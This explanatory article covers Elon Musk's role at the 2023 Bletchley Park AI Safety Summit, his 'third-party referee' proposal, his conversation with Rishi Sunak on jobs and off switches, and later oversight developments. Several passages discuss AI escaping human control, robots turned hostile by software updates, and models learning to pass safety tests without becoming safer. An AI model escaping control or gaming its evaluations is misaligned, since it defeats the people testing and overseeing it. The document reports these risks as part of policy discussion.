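# Elon Musk at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI summit and his conversation with Rishi Sunak

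## The summit and Musk's part in it

The AI Safety Summit was an international conference on the risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence. The British government held it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and owned the social network X, attended. On the first day he called AI one of the biggest threats to humanity and asked for a "third-party referee" to watch the companies that build it. On the evening of 2 November he held a public conversation with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, at Lancaster House in London, where he predicted that AI would one day make jobs unnecessary.

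### Why Britain called the summit

Sunak gave his reasons six days before the summit, in a speech at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. Sunak (2023) argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that the only organisations then testing AI for safety were the ones developing it. He said they did not always know what their models might become capable of, and competition gave them a reason to hurry. But he thought a government could hardly write good laws for something it did not yet understand, so he proposed to build the state's ability to test AI rather than rush into regulation. He announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models, which a later government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. He wanted countries at the summit to agree the first international statement on what the risks were. He also wanted a global panel of experts,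 modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on the state of the science.

Sunak was careful about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic harm to humanity's future. He quoted a statement in which hundreds of AI experts had ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but he told his audience not to lose sleep over it, since some experts think it will never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the outcome would be so bad if it did happen, and because many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of it.

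He also had national motives. He said openly that a country that led in safe AI would attract jobs and investment. PoliticsHome reported a diplomatic motive as well. The European Union and the United States had already begun to shape AI regulation, which left a gap for Britain to fill on the risks of the most advanced models.

The organisers called those models frontier AI. An introductory paper in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance defined the term as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Officials limited the agenda to two dangers: misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, where an advanced system no longer acts in line with human values and intentions. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and to each country's own policy,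 although Musk later brought up mass automation at Lancaster House.

Not everyone liked that choice of subject. Bloomberg's *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit* described a week-long quarrel over it. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, hoped that "Terminator" scenarios would not crowd out practical, near-term harms. Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, accused rivals of playing up existential risk to capture their regulators, a charge that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called preposterous. Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit for Sunak, replied that the summit was about "next year's models" and that people overstated the divide between short-term and long-term risk. Musk's involvement added to the worry, because he had just spoken on a podcast about AI causing "the extinction of humanity". The programme was broader than the critics feared. Marietje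 Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who chaired one of the roundtables, said in *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* that it had left a good deal of room for present-day harms such as discrimination and disinformation.

### Who came and what they agreed

The organisers planned for around 100 participants, and the press repeated that figure during the event. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) later put the number at approximately 150 over the two days. The higher figure fits better with the official list of confirmed attendees, another page of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance. The list has 120 entries: 27 governments besides the host, 40 companies and related organisations, 46 universities, institutes and civil society groups, and seven multilateral bodies. It includes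 the Chinese firms Alibaba and Tencent, as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also includes the Chinese government, whose invitation Sunak had to defend at home.

Several heads of government stayed away, including President Joe Biden, who sent Vice-President Kamala Harris, and Emmanuel Macron of France. Before the summit opened, The Irish News (2023) reported that Downing Street had already denied that world leaders were snubbing it.

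On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, they recognise the benefits of AI and warn that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intends it. They resolve to identify the risks together and build policies in response, while accepting that each country's approach may differ. The Declaration contains no binding rules and creates no enforcement body. Robert Trager, director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said the same day that it was "short on details" about how countries would work together, in the University of Oxford's *Leading AI nations convene for day one of the UK AI Summit* (2023).

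The guest list included 28 governments, counting Britain, and 28 countries signed the Declaration, but the two lists differ slightly. Chile signed but was not on the guest list. New Zealand was on the guest list but did not join the Declaration until October 2024.

On the second day, the countries also backed a scientific report on frontier AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A smaller group of governments and companies, including Musk's, endorsed testing new models before release.

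### Musk's record on AI

Musk had been warning since 2014 that AI might threaten human survival. He told Sunak at Lancaster House that he had been "somewhat of a Cassandra", as Henshall (2023) reported in *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*. In September 2017, he wrote on Twitter that competition between nations for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war (Fortune, 2023). He also said that year that AI was a far greater risk than North Korea.

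He had also helped to build the industry he was warning about. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. He co-chaired it with Sam Altman and contributed to its original $1 billion of funding. He left in 2018, and accounts of why differ. Henshall gives Musk's public reason, a conflict of interest with his work at Tesla. *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023), a Financial Times report in the Irish Times, attributes his departure to clashes over AI safety but doesn't name a source. Both may be true. Musk's case against OpenAI and Altman went to trial in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. He lost, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.

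In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter that called for a pause in the development of advanced AI. In July he announced an AI company, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The Irish Times reported that xAI had hired well-known researchers, wanted to "understand the true nature of the universe" and was aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with human-level intelligence. Critics suggested that Musk had wanted the pause so that he could catch up with OpenAI. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but also with Musk having worried about AI for nine years and concluded that he should build advanced AI himself.

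Musk had a theory of how xAI would be safe. Soon after the launch, he told two members of the US Congress that a "maximally curious" AI, one that tries to understand the universe, would be "pro-humanity". This theory relies on the AI's own goals to keep it safe, whereas the referee he asked for at Bletchley would be a body of people outside the company. Little else about xAI was public when the summit opened, although its first model was nearly ready. The company gave it to a group of testers the weekend after the summit (GZERO Media, 2023).

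### Whom he represented

Most newspapers introduced Musk by his older companies. The Irish Times, for example, called him the Tesla chief executive and owner of SpaceX and X. Of his companies, the list of confirmed attendees names only "XAI". The UK government's *DSIT ministerial meetings, October to December 2023* (2024) also records that a technology minister, Jonathan Berry, met xAI on 20 October to discuss the summit. The government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists xAI as one of ten companies whose leaders took part in the session on testing on 2 November.

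*Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, October to December 2023* (2024), the UK government's register of Sunak's own meetings, does not fit with the other documents. Its entry for 2 November reads "Tesla Inc/SpaceX/X Corp" and gives the purpose as the development of AI, its safety and regulation, and the technology ecosystem. The entry may refer to the Lancaster House conversation or to a private meeting around it, but it gives no place or person's name.

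Musk probably had his seat at Bletchley Park through xAI. No published paper puts his name next to the company's, but the inference is strong because none of his other companies was on the list. The xAI connection affects how one hears his worries about AI. He was a competitor of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, not just a car and rocket maker criticizing the industry from outside, and any referee would have had to watch his company too.

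### His two days

Schaake recalled that guests had to pass security between seven and eight on the first morning, but the programme did not start until half past ten, so ministers, executives and academics talked over coffee in between. A photograph from that day in The National's *The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park* (2023) shows Musk with Georgii Dubynskyi, Ukraine's deputy minister for digital transformation. Another shows him in the opening plenary, as does a news agency picture in DW's *AI summit in UK seeks global consensus on mitigating risk* (2023). King Charles addressed the delegates by recorded video. In the opening session the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, surprised some of those present by announcing an American AI safety institute just after the British had announced theirs.

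There is less evidence about what Musk did after the plenary. Bloomberg cited two unnamed attendees. One, a diplomat, said that delegates from technology companies and civil society "mobbed" him between sessions and that he "held court". The other said that he listened quietly in the session on losing control of AI, which participants had nicknamed the "Group of Death". Nothing contradicts either account, but each comes from a single person.

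The session itself is better documented, because the UK government published a summary of each roundtable the same day in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired this session. The participants judged the AI systems of 2023 fairly easy to control, because the systems needed a human to prompt them, generally failed at planning over time towards a goal, and could do little in the physical or digital world by themselves. They thought future models would probably improve on each of these points, and might then consider actions that their developers had neither foreseen nor intended.

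The group concluded that existing models posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to escape human control to any great extent. But the evidence was not good enough to rule out that a future model might pose an existential threat. Given that uncertainty, according to the summary, stronger measures in the near term "may be suitable", including tighter restrictions on some aspects of frontier development or "potentially even a pause". The benefits of existing AI would remain available while researchers worked on safety. The group recognised that a pause would work only if governments could stop "bad actors" from getting round it. Testing in secure environments and deciding which choices people should never hand over to an AI system did not need to wait.

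Musk had signed a call for a pause in March, but nothing in the summary links that passage to him. The summary names the chair but attributes no view to any participant, and if Bloomberg's source was right, Musk said little or nothing in the room. Britain published the text as chair of the summit and stated that it was not government policy, so the mention of a pause did not commit anyone to one.

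Musk's movements on the second day are less certain. According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance, Sunak was to meet a small group of governments, companies and experts on 2 November while ministers met in parallel. xAI took part in the small group, but its representative is not named in the official record. At his closing press conference that day, Sunak said he was delighted that Musk "was attending and participating yesterday" (BreakingNews.ie, 2023), which confirms Musk's attendance only on the first day.

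On 2 November, Musk posted a cartoon on X in which figures representing Britain, the United States, Europe and China each speak aloud about the danger of AI to humankind while privately thinking about how to develop it first. Above it he wrote "Sigh". The Irish Times placed the post several hours before the summit, but the post is dated 2 November, and Griffin (2023), in *Elon Musk mocks politicians at AI summit ahead of interview*, put it after the talks and hours before the conversation with Sunak. Griffin and most of the press took it as mockery of the governments' motives.

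The race between states shown in the cartoon was also an old theme of Musk's, and in 2017 he had called it a likely cause of war. His critics had said much the same about him since the spring, that he talked of danger while hurrying to build. A person can believe that governments are racing and still want them to meet. The day before, Musk had called the summit "timely" and applauded Sunak for holding it, as Villegas (2023) reported in *Elon Musk calls for the AI summit to establish 'third-party referee'*.

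## The warning and the call for a third-party referee

Musk made his best-known remark of the summit to the PA news agency on the first day: "I think AI is one of the biggest threats." The Journal's *AI 'one of the biggest threats' to humanity, warns Elon Musk* reported his reasoning. He argued that people are not stronger or faster than other creatures, only more intelligent, and now they faced something "far more intelligent than us". He called AI an existential risk and potentially the most pressing one, given how fast it was advancing. He was not sure people could control it, but he thought they could aspire to guide it in a direction that would benefit them.

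Superior intelligence would make a machine powerful, but it would be a threat only if it also pursued something people did not want, and the argument does not explain why it would. A day earlier, on Joe Rogan's podcast, Musk had offered one explanation. Some environmentalists, he said, were "extinctionists" who saw humanity as a plague on the earth, and people at technology firms shared their outlook. If they programmed an AI, its "utility function", the measure of success it tries to maximise, would be human extinction. LBC's *Elon Musk* (2023) identified his example as Les Knight, founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, who believes that the best thing people can do for the planet is to stop having children, which is very different from engineering anyone's death. Musk's other evidence was that ChatGPT would write a poem in praise of Joe Biden but not of Donald Trump, which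 suggests at most that training can give a model a political slant.

The Star (2023) reported that few people shared this reading of the danger. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that "speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" should not crowd out more immediate challenges. But Musk had also told Rogan that the most likely outcome of AI was a good one. Newsio reported that when Sky News asked him at Bletchley whether he still thought AI was a threat to humanity, he replied only, "It's a risk." In September he had put the chance that AI "will kill us all" above zero but low. He thought disaster was unlikely but bad enough to prepare for, a steadier view than the headlines suggested.

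### The referee

When Rogan asked Musk what the summit should achieve, he said he didn't know, perhaps some kind of regulatory oversight. At Bletchley the next day he was more definite. Reuters reported him saying that the aim was a "framework for insight" that would let an independent referee observe the leading AI companies and "at least sound the alarm if they have concerns". He said "we", as if this were the summit's goal. Sunak had announced no such goal, although his plan for a government testing body came close.

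Musk told PA that he was not pushing for a particular policy and did not know what the fair rules were. He wanted neutral third parties to find out what was going on first. Proposals for rules would follow, and the AI companies would help to shape them, much as the teams in a sport might agree on what was fair. "You've got to start with insight before you do oversight," he said. Villegas reported that Musk worried governments would "jump the gun" and write rules without the necessary knowledge. Sunak had given much the same reason for not rushing to legislate.

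Musk had used both the word and the comparison seven weeks earlier. On 13 September 2023 he attended a closed forum on AI at the US Senate and told reporters afterwards that it was "important for us to have a referee", as in sport. Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a ‘referee’* quoted him on how regulation would develop. A group would form to understand the situation, rules would be proposed, industry would object, and a consensus would eventually lead to law. He thought the United States would probably end up with a separate AI agency like the one that regulates aviation, though Congress was "not yet" ready. Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* (2023) reported that he called for a federal department of AI that day. At Bletchley he was therefore asking for the first stage of a plan he already had. British coverage largely left out the later stages,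 which included an agency and binding law.

At Lancaster House on the evening of 2 November, Musk described the referee differently again, saying that the right way to think about the matter was "for government to be a referee to make sure the public safety is addressed". He said most software did not need a referee because a crashed app is not a catastrophe, but digital superintelligence might put the public at risk. His car, rocket and satellite businesses dealt with regulators all over the world, and he said he disagreed with probably less than one per cent of their rules. He granted that regulation would be annoying, as people in Silicon Valley who had never dealt with a regulator feared.

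Sunak asked whether governments could build up expertise fast enough. Musk answered that AI was growing in capability at least fivefold a year and that government was not used to such speed. He said it would be "very powerful" for a government just to see what was happening and tell the public what worried it, even without firm regulations or enforcement powers. Sunak replied, "Well, hopefully we can do better than that." The exchange, which appears in the transcript published in Skeptic's *Are Governments Prepared to Keep AI Safe?*, was the closest they came to disagreeing about regulation.

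The referee Musk proposed on 1 November would have had less power than a sporting one. A football referee applies rules that exist before the match and can award a penalty or send a player off, and no team may decline to have one. Musk's referee would have had no rules to apply and no sanction beyond speaking out. Musk did not say who would appoint the referee, or what would happen if a company refused access. The analogy fits the later stage of his plan better, since sports clubs often help write the rules.

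A body that can only warn still has some advantages. A government can set one up without waiting for legislation, and it does not fix rules in place while the technology is changing. A specific warning from people who have examined a model might influence customers, investors or legislators. But somebody has to act on it. Musk himself signed a public warning in March 2023, the letter calling for a pause, and he told Rogan that he "didn't think that people would actually pause". A referee would have access inside the companies that the letter's signatories lacked, and the rest of the proposal depends on that access.

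### What the governments and companies agreed

The agreement of 2 November is weaker on access than it sounded. The UK government published it as a chair's statement on behalf of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including xAI. China was not a party. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. They acknowledged that developers and governments share responsibility for rigorously assessing new models before and after release.

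The text contains few binding commitments. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances", to invest in their own capacity for testing, and they "will plan to" share methods and work towards common standards. The text makes developers responsible for devising and carrying out safety tests, but it does not require a company to hand over a model, set how early a government would see it, or let anyone delay a release. It also does not provide for warning the public. Governments would share results with other countries where the model was going into use, when they could do so safely and appropriately.

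Some accounts described a firmer commitment than the statement did. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from that month, reported that eight leading laboratories had agreed to give several governments early access to their models. Companies may have given such assurances separately, but the statement contains none. Sunak's summary at Lancaster House was closer to the text. He said the meeting had agreed that, "ideally", governments should test models before release.

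The AI Safety Institute was the more solid result, and it resembled Musk's first-stage referee more than either man remarked. Its job was to evaluate misuse, effects on society, the security of AI systems and loss of control, and its first milestone was to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024. The Center for AI Safety explained that the institute was not a regulator and would not make government policy. Unlike Musk's referee, it belonged to a government and tested models rather than watching companies. Both would depend on AI companies to give them access.

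Some companies did give the institute access to their models. The institute and its new American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the company released it in October 2024, but neither body gained the power to stop a release. In February 2025 the British government, by then under Labour, renamed the institute and shifted its focus more towards crime and national security. That summer the Trump administration renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

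### xAI's own record

Musk's company would have been one of those under observation, so its conduct is some test of how seriously he meant the proposal. The first evidence came within days, when xAI released Grok to its first testers. The company promised to "work towards developing reliable safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use", but the Center for AI Safety, whose director advised xAI, noted that it had published nothing about the model's potential for misuse or its hazardous capabilities. The stakes were modest because Grok-1 was weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, but xAI had just endorsed a statement about rigorously assessing new models before release.

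In May 2024, at the follow-up summit in Seoul, xAI joined fifteen other organisations in making more exact, though voluntary, commitments, set out in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the law firm Freshfields, the main commitments were that each company would publish a safety framework naming the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

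xAI published an eight-page draft in February 2025 and set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. It missed that deadline, according to the watchdog group The Midas Project, whose finding Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, relayed. In July it released Grok 4 without the safety report, or "system card", that leading laboratories usually publish alongside a new model. Fortune (2025) pointed out that xAI had never joined the White House commitments of 2023 on such reports, but that its Seoul commitments included disclosing what its models could do and how people might misuse them. A finished framework and a short report on Grok 4 both appeared in August, some weeks after the public had begun using the model.

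The next version of the framework came on 30 December 2025, two days before California's law on frontier AI took effect. xAI (2025) stated that this version complied with the law. The company was on time for this legal duty after being late with a voluntary promise. Two cases prove little, but the difference is relevant to Musk's belief that insight without enforcement would be powerful.

The Bletchley statement concerned government testing of models before release, and such testing of xAI's models has a formal basis in the United States. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records that in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft that cover evaluations before deployment. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so this brought the number of laboratories to five. The Decoder's *US government now has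 pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that companies also supplied versions with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the models' underlying capabilities. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. They give the government insight but do little for the public, whom Musk's referee was supposed to alert.

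### From a neutral referee to rival laboratories

Musk took his most demanding position in August 2024, when he said on X that California should probably pass SB 1047, though he called it a tough call. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and hire outside auditors every year, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them. It had penalties, which the referee he proposed at Bletchley lacked, and it would have applied to a company training models on xAI's scale. His support is therefore hard to reconcile with the suspicion that he only wanted to slow his competitors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

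By July 2026, Musk favored a smaller role for government. In an interview with *The Economist* that month, he proposed that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and give each other a week or two of early access to new models. He thought government should step in only if a company flagged a problem that the developer was not working to fix. His reason was that someone in government without deep technical understanding would find it "quite difficult" to know whether a model should be released (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Sunak had raised the same problem with him in 2023, and Musk had concluded then that a government with insight alone could still do a great deal. The companies already had a body for sharing information about threats, the Frontier Model Forum, but xAI was not a member.

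He was inconsistent even within the month. On 14 July Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded "Frontier AI Standards Body", overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become binding rules. Musk publicly endorsed the plan, according to Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*. Such a body would be closer to what he had asked for at Bletchley than the peer review he recommended days later.

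The argument grew more urgent in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the race to superintelligence. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models. Musk wrote on X that "Dario is right". Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, counted him as one of three chief executives publicly calling for a global slowdown, but this overstated his position. Two days later, speaking by video to the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, Musk said he agreed with Amodei about how dangerous AI was but was not endorsing a specific regulatory plan. 李, in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, published a partial transcript in Chinese.

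His own remedy was again peer review, in which xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese companies would each let competitors run safety tests on a model before its release. *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Instead of grading your own homework, you would at least have competitors grading your ...". He had used almost the same phrase about the alarm at Bletchley, but now competitors would raise it instead of a referee.

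Musk gave several arguments for this version, according to 李. Developers overlook their own mistakes, as authors do when they proofread their own books. A model trained against one set of tests may learn to pass them without becoming safer, so several teams with different tests would catch more. Companies could audit the logs to see whether a tester was copying the model, and the arrangement could begin at once, without a United Nations assembly. He compared it to the film industry's rating system, which Hollywood adopted to keep government censors away. He acknowledged that Congress might eventually create a regulator as well.

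Rivals have the skill that Musk finds lacking in officials, and a strong reason to look for faults. They also have a reason to exaggerate those faults or delay a competitor's launch. Or they may go easy on one another, since each will be reviewed in turn. Sports hire neutral referees to avoid these temptations, and Musk's 2023 proposal avoided them too. The film comparison raises a further doubt, because Hollywood's ratings served to prevent outside regulation.

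Three days after that talk, King Charles gathered AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland to discuss common principles. He had spoken to the Bletchley delegates by video in 2023, and in his prepared speech for this meeting he asked for reassurance that "we will not lose control of our destiny". Attendees included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Hassabis, and senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic. Koopman (2026), in *Musk skips King's AI safety summit with world's biggest tech chiefs*, reported that Musk did not attend but gave no reason, and little can be inferred from one missed meeting. The group met again on 4 December to publish ten principles, including that humans must always be in control of the technology. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) listed Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies represented.

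### The outside evaluators

Meanwhile, two of xAI's competitors promised to admit something like the referee Musk had called for in 2023. Amodei's essay promised outside evaluators desks, badges, access to Anthropic's training and safety procedures, and the right to publish their main findings without editorial control. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, reported that Musk voiced support within hours. B.T.'s *AI-opråb om for høj hastighed får opbakning fra Musk og Altman* (2026) reported that Sam Altman went further and said OpenAI would do the same.

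Both companies followed through that autumn. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described OpenAI's agreements with four organisations, including METR. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These evaluators can observe a company from within and tell the public what worries them, which is almost exactly what Musk asked for at Bletchley. However, they are there at the company's invitation and on its terms.

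Companies have been less receptive to compulsory inspections. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A law signed in July 2026 made Illinois the first American state to require large frontier AI developers to undergo annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

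## The Lancaster House conversation on jobs, off switches and China

Musk and Sunak spoke on a small stage in a gilded room at Lancaster House, in front of a few dozen invited business leaders, TechCentral reported. No broadcaster carried the event live, and nobody filmed it independently, according to The Irish News. *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* (Taylor, 2023) reproduced Musk's post of the recording on X, dated 2 November. The Irish Times put the conversation's length at 40 minutes and The Irish News at 50. IoT World Today's *Elon Musk Calls AI Force for Good at AI Safety Summit* put it at an hour and mentioned questions from the audience, which other reporters may not have counted.

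The transcript in Skeptic is the most convenient text, but it is incomplete. Though its editors describe their changes as minor, it omits the exchanges on off switches and moderation, as well as Sunak's remark that work gives people meaning. Henshall quoted Musk calling himself "somewhat of a Cassandra", but the transcript has "somewhat concerned". Readers have to rely on press reports and video clips for the missing passages. The editors add in their introduction that the two men spoke privately at the prime minister's residence beforehand, which may be the meeting with Musk's companies listed in Sunak's register.

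### Whether anyone will need a job

Sunak raised jobs because people asked him about them more than about anything else to do with AI. Musk replied that "there will come a point where no job is needed". He said people could still work for personal satisfaction, but the AI would be able to do everything. He gave no date and said it was hard to tell exactly when that would happen.

Musk had watched OpenAI's models improve from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and he thought that if the trend continued, it would lead to an intelligence far above the human level. New technologies usually follow an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Musk expected AI to stay on the steep part for a long time. He thought that once machines were smarter than the smartest person, human work would no longer be needed.

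Musk compared such a machine to a magic genie that grants unlimited wishes, partly as a warning, since stories about genies tend to end badly. He said goods and services would never run short, and computers would take over dangerous, uncomfortable or tedious work. People would not need a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to cover essentials, because they would have a "universal high income". He called this a leveller, since everyone would have access to the genie. But he said people might struggle to find meaning in life. On this point he mentioned sport, where people still race each other and find it fulfilling even though a machine can go faster than any sprinter.

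He recommended Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines run a society without scarcity, as a picture of this future. Data Center Dynamics objected that neither the novels nor Musk explained how a society gets there from capitalism. This gap is the weakest part of his case. Machines that produce goods cheaply enrich their owners first, and everyone else shares in the gains only through lower prices, wages, shares in the companies or taxes. A person with access to a very clever chatbot may have an excellent tutor but still needs an income to pay the rent.

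Sunak preferred to call AI a "co-pilot" that helps people do their jobs better and leaves them in charge. Data Center Dynamics also questioned this, because Sunak had said earlier that day that AI could let a caseworker in the benefits department do a week's work in an hour. A tool that saves so much time can eliminate many jobs without fully replacing any one worker, though the department might instead use the time to serve claimants better.

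Sunak was also uneasy about a life without work. In a clip on Dailymotion, he tells Musk that work gives people purpose and asks where they would find their drive if much of it disappeared. Musk answered with a joke about himself. Forrest (2023), in *Sunak clashes with Elon Musk*, quoted him as saying that he often had to suspend disbelief when working at three in the morning, because he could just wait for the AI to do it. He carried on anyway, which gives some support to Sunak's view of work, though Musk's job is unusual.

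### The MIT figure

Sunak's main evidence that new jobs would replace old ones was a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He recalled it as finding that about 60 per cent of jobs had not existed 40 years earlier, but he had the period wrong.

He was probably thinking of a draft of *New Frontiers* by Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller (2021), which estimated that most Americans worked in kinds of job added since 1940. The finished paper, by Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), put the share at roughly 60 per cent in 2018, almost 80 years later. The economists used an index of about 35,000 job titles that the US Census Bureau keeps for classifying what people write on their forms. They compared successive editions to see when each title first appeared, such as "airplane designer" in 1950 and "fingernail technician" in 2000. The Bureau does not count how many people hold each title,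 so they assumed that if half the titles in an occupation were new, half its workers had new jobs. They describe the result as approximate.

*What makes new work different from more work?* (MIT Stone Center, 2026), a later paper by the same economists, covers a period closer to the one Sunak named. It reports that 18 per cent of American workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. This figure is based on workers' own descriptions of their jobs, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. Even so, Sunak's number was probably about three times too high for a span of 40 years.

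The 2024 paper was also less comforting than Sunak's use of it suggested. It matched the text of patents to descriptions of occupations to separate inventions that do a worker's tasks from those that make the worker's output more useful. Employment shrank in occupations exposed to the first kind and grew in those exposed to the second. The job-destroying effect seemed to have grown stronger over the past four decades, while the job-creating effect had not, though the economists cautioned that their measures were too rough to settle this.

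Even the correct figure would not refute Musk's argument. New jobs appeared in the past because new products and services required expertise that only people could supply. A machine able to do everything could do the new jobs too. The disagreement therefore depends on whether anyone will build such a machine, which eighty years of census records cannot settle.

### Musk's later dates and the labour market

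Musk has since given dates for his predictions. In November 2025 he told an investment forum in Washington that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years, and compared having a job to growing vegetables in the garden when one could buy them at the shop. Fortune (2026) reported that he also expected money to become irrelevant eventually. In September 2026, according to money.ro's *Musk*, he told a G20 meeting that there would be more than a billion humanoid robots within a decade, each producing five times as much as a person.

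The economists Fortune consulted doubted when full automation would arrive more than whether it would. Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania agreed that it was coming, but said that robots remained expensive and specialised, and that progress in machinery tends to get harder after two centuries of effort. Samuel Solomon of Temple University thought the harder question was whether politicians would ensure that everyone benefited. Tesla's own robot, Optimus, gave some reason for Marinescu's caution. At a company event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus handing out water raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that such incidents had made people question how autonomous the robots were.

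On 29 September 2026, sitting beside President Trump at the White House, Musk sounded much more like Sunak. "Jobs are going to change. Jobs have always changed," he said (Gulf News, 2026). He gave the example of the human "computers" who once filled whole buildings doing calculations by hand. Machines took over that work but left people plenty of other occupations, which is the pattern Musk had told Sunak would end. He still predicted a universal high income, however, so he had not withdrawn his 2023 claim.

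So far the American labour market looks slow rather than vanishing. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) put unemployment at 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000 that month. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is a small number for such a large workforce, and companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The count also leaves out people whom firms never hire.

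Income figures are less encouraging for the idea that AI is a leveller. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of American national income in the third quarter of 2026. The International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported that the year was on course to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929. The decline started long before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole explanation. But a universal high income would require workers' share to rise, or some other way of sharing out the proceeds.

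### Off switches

Musk said a person can escape a Tesla by running up a flight of stairs, but a humanoid robot "can basically chase you anywhere". LBC's *Sunak branded ‘out of touch’ for saying people should give up pay* quotes him as then asking what would happen if the robots received a software update one day and were "not so friendly any more". He proposed an off switch that would put the robot into a "safe state". Data Center Dynamics gives the most precise wording, a "hardwired local cutoff that you can't update from the Internet".

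A stop button on a phone app, or a spoken command to stop, relies on the robot's software to obey it, and a hostile or faulty update could change that software. A switch wired into the power supply to the motors works whatever the software does. Because the switch is local, it needs no network connection that could fail or that an attacker could block. Practical problems remain, such as how to reach a switch on the body of a robot that is chasing you, or what a safe state is for a robot carrying someone downstairs. But engineers have dealt with similar problems in factories and lifts, and Musk's answer is a good one for the danger he described.

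Sunak remarked that films with this plot all end with somebody turning the machine off, and said the summit had discussed off switches too. The summit had discussed them chiefly for AI models, a different kind of machine. Its roundtable on the role of scientists, chaired by the British government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, concluded, in discussing new designs for AI models, that "we need to add non-removable off switches", according to the UK government's summaries.

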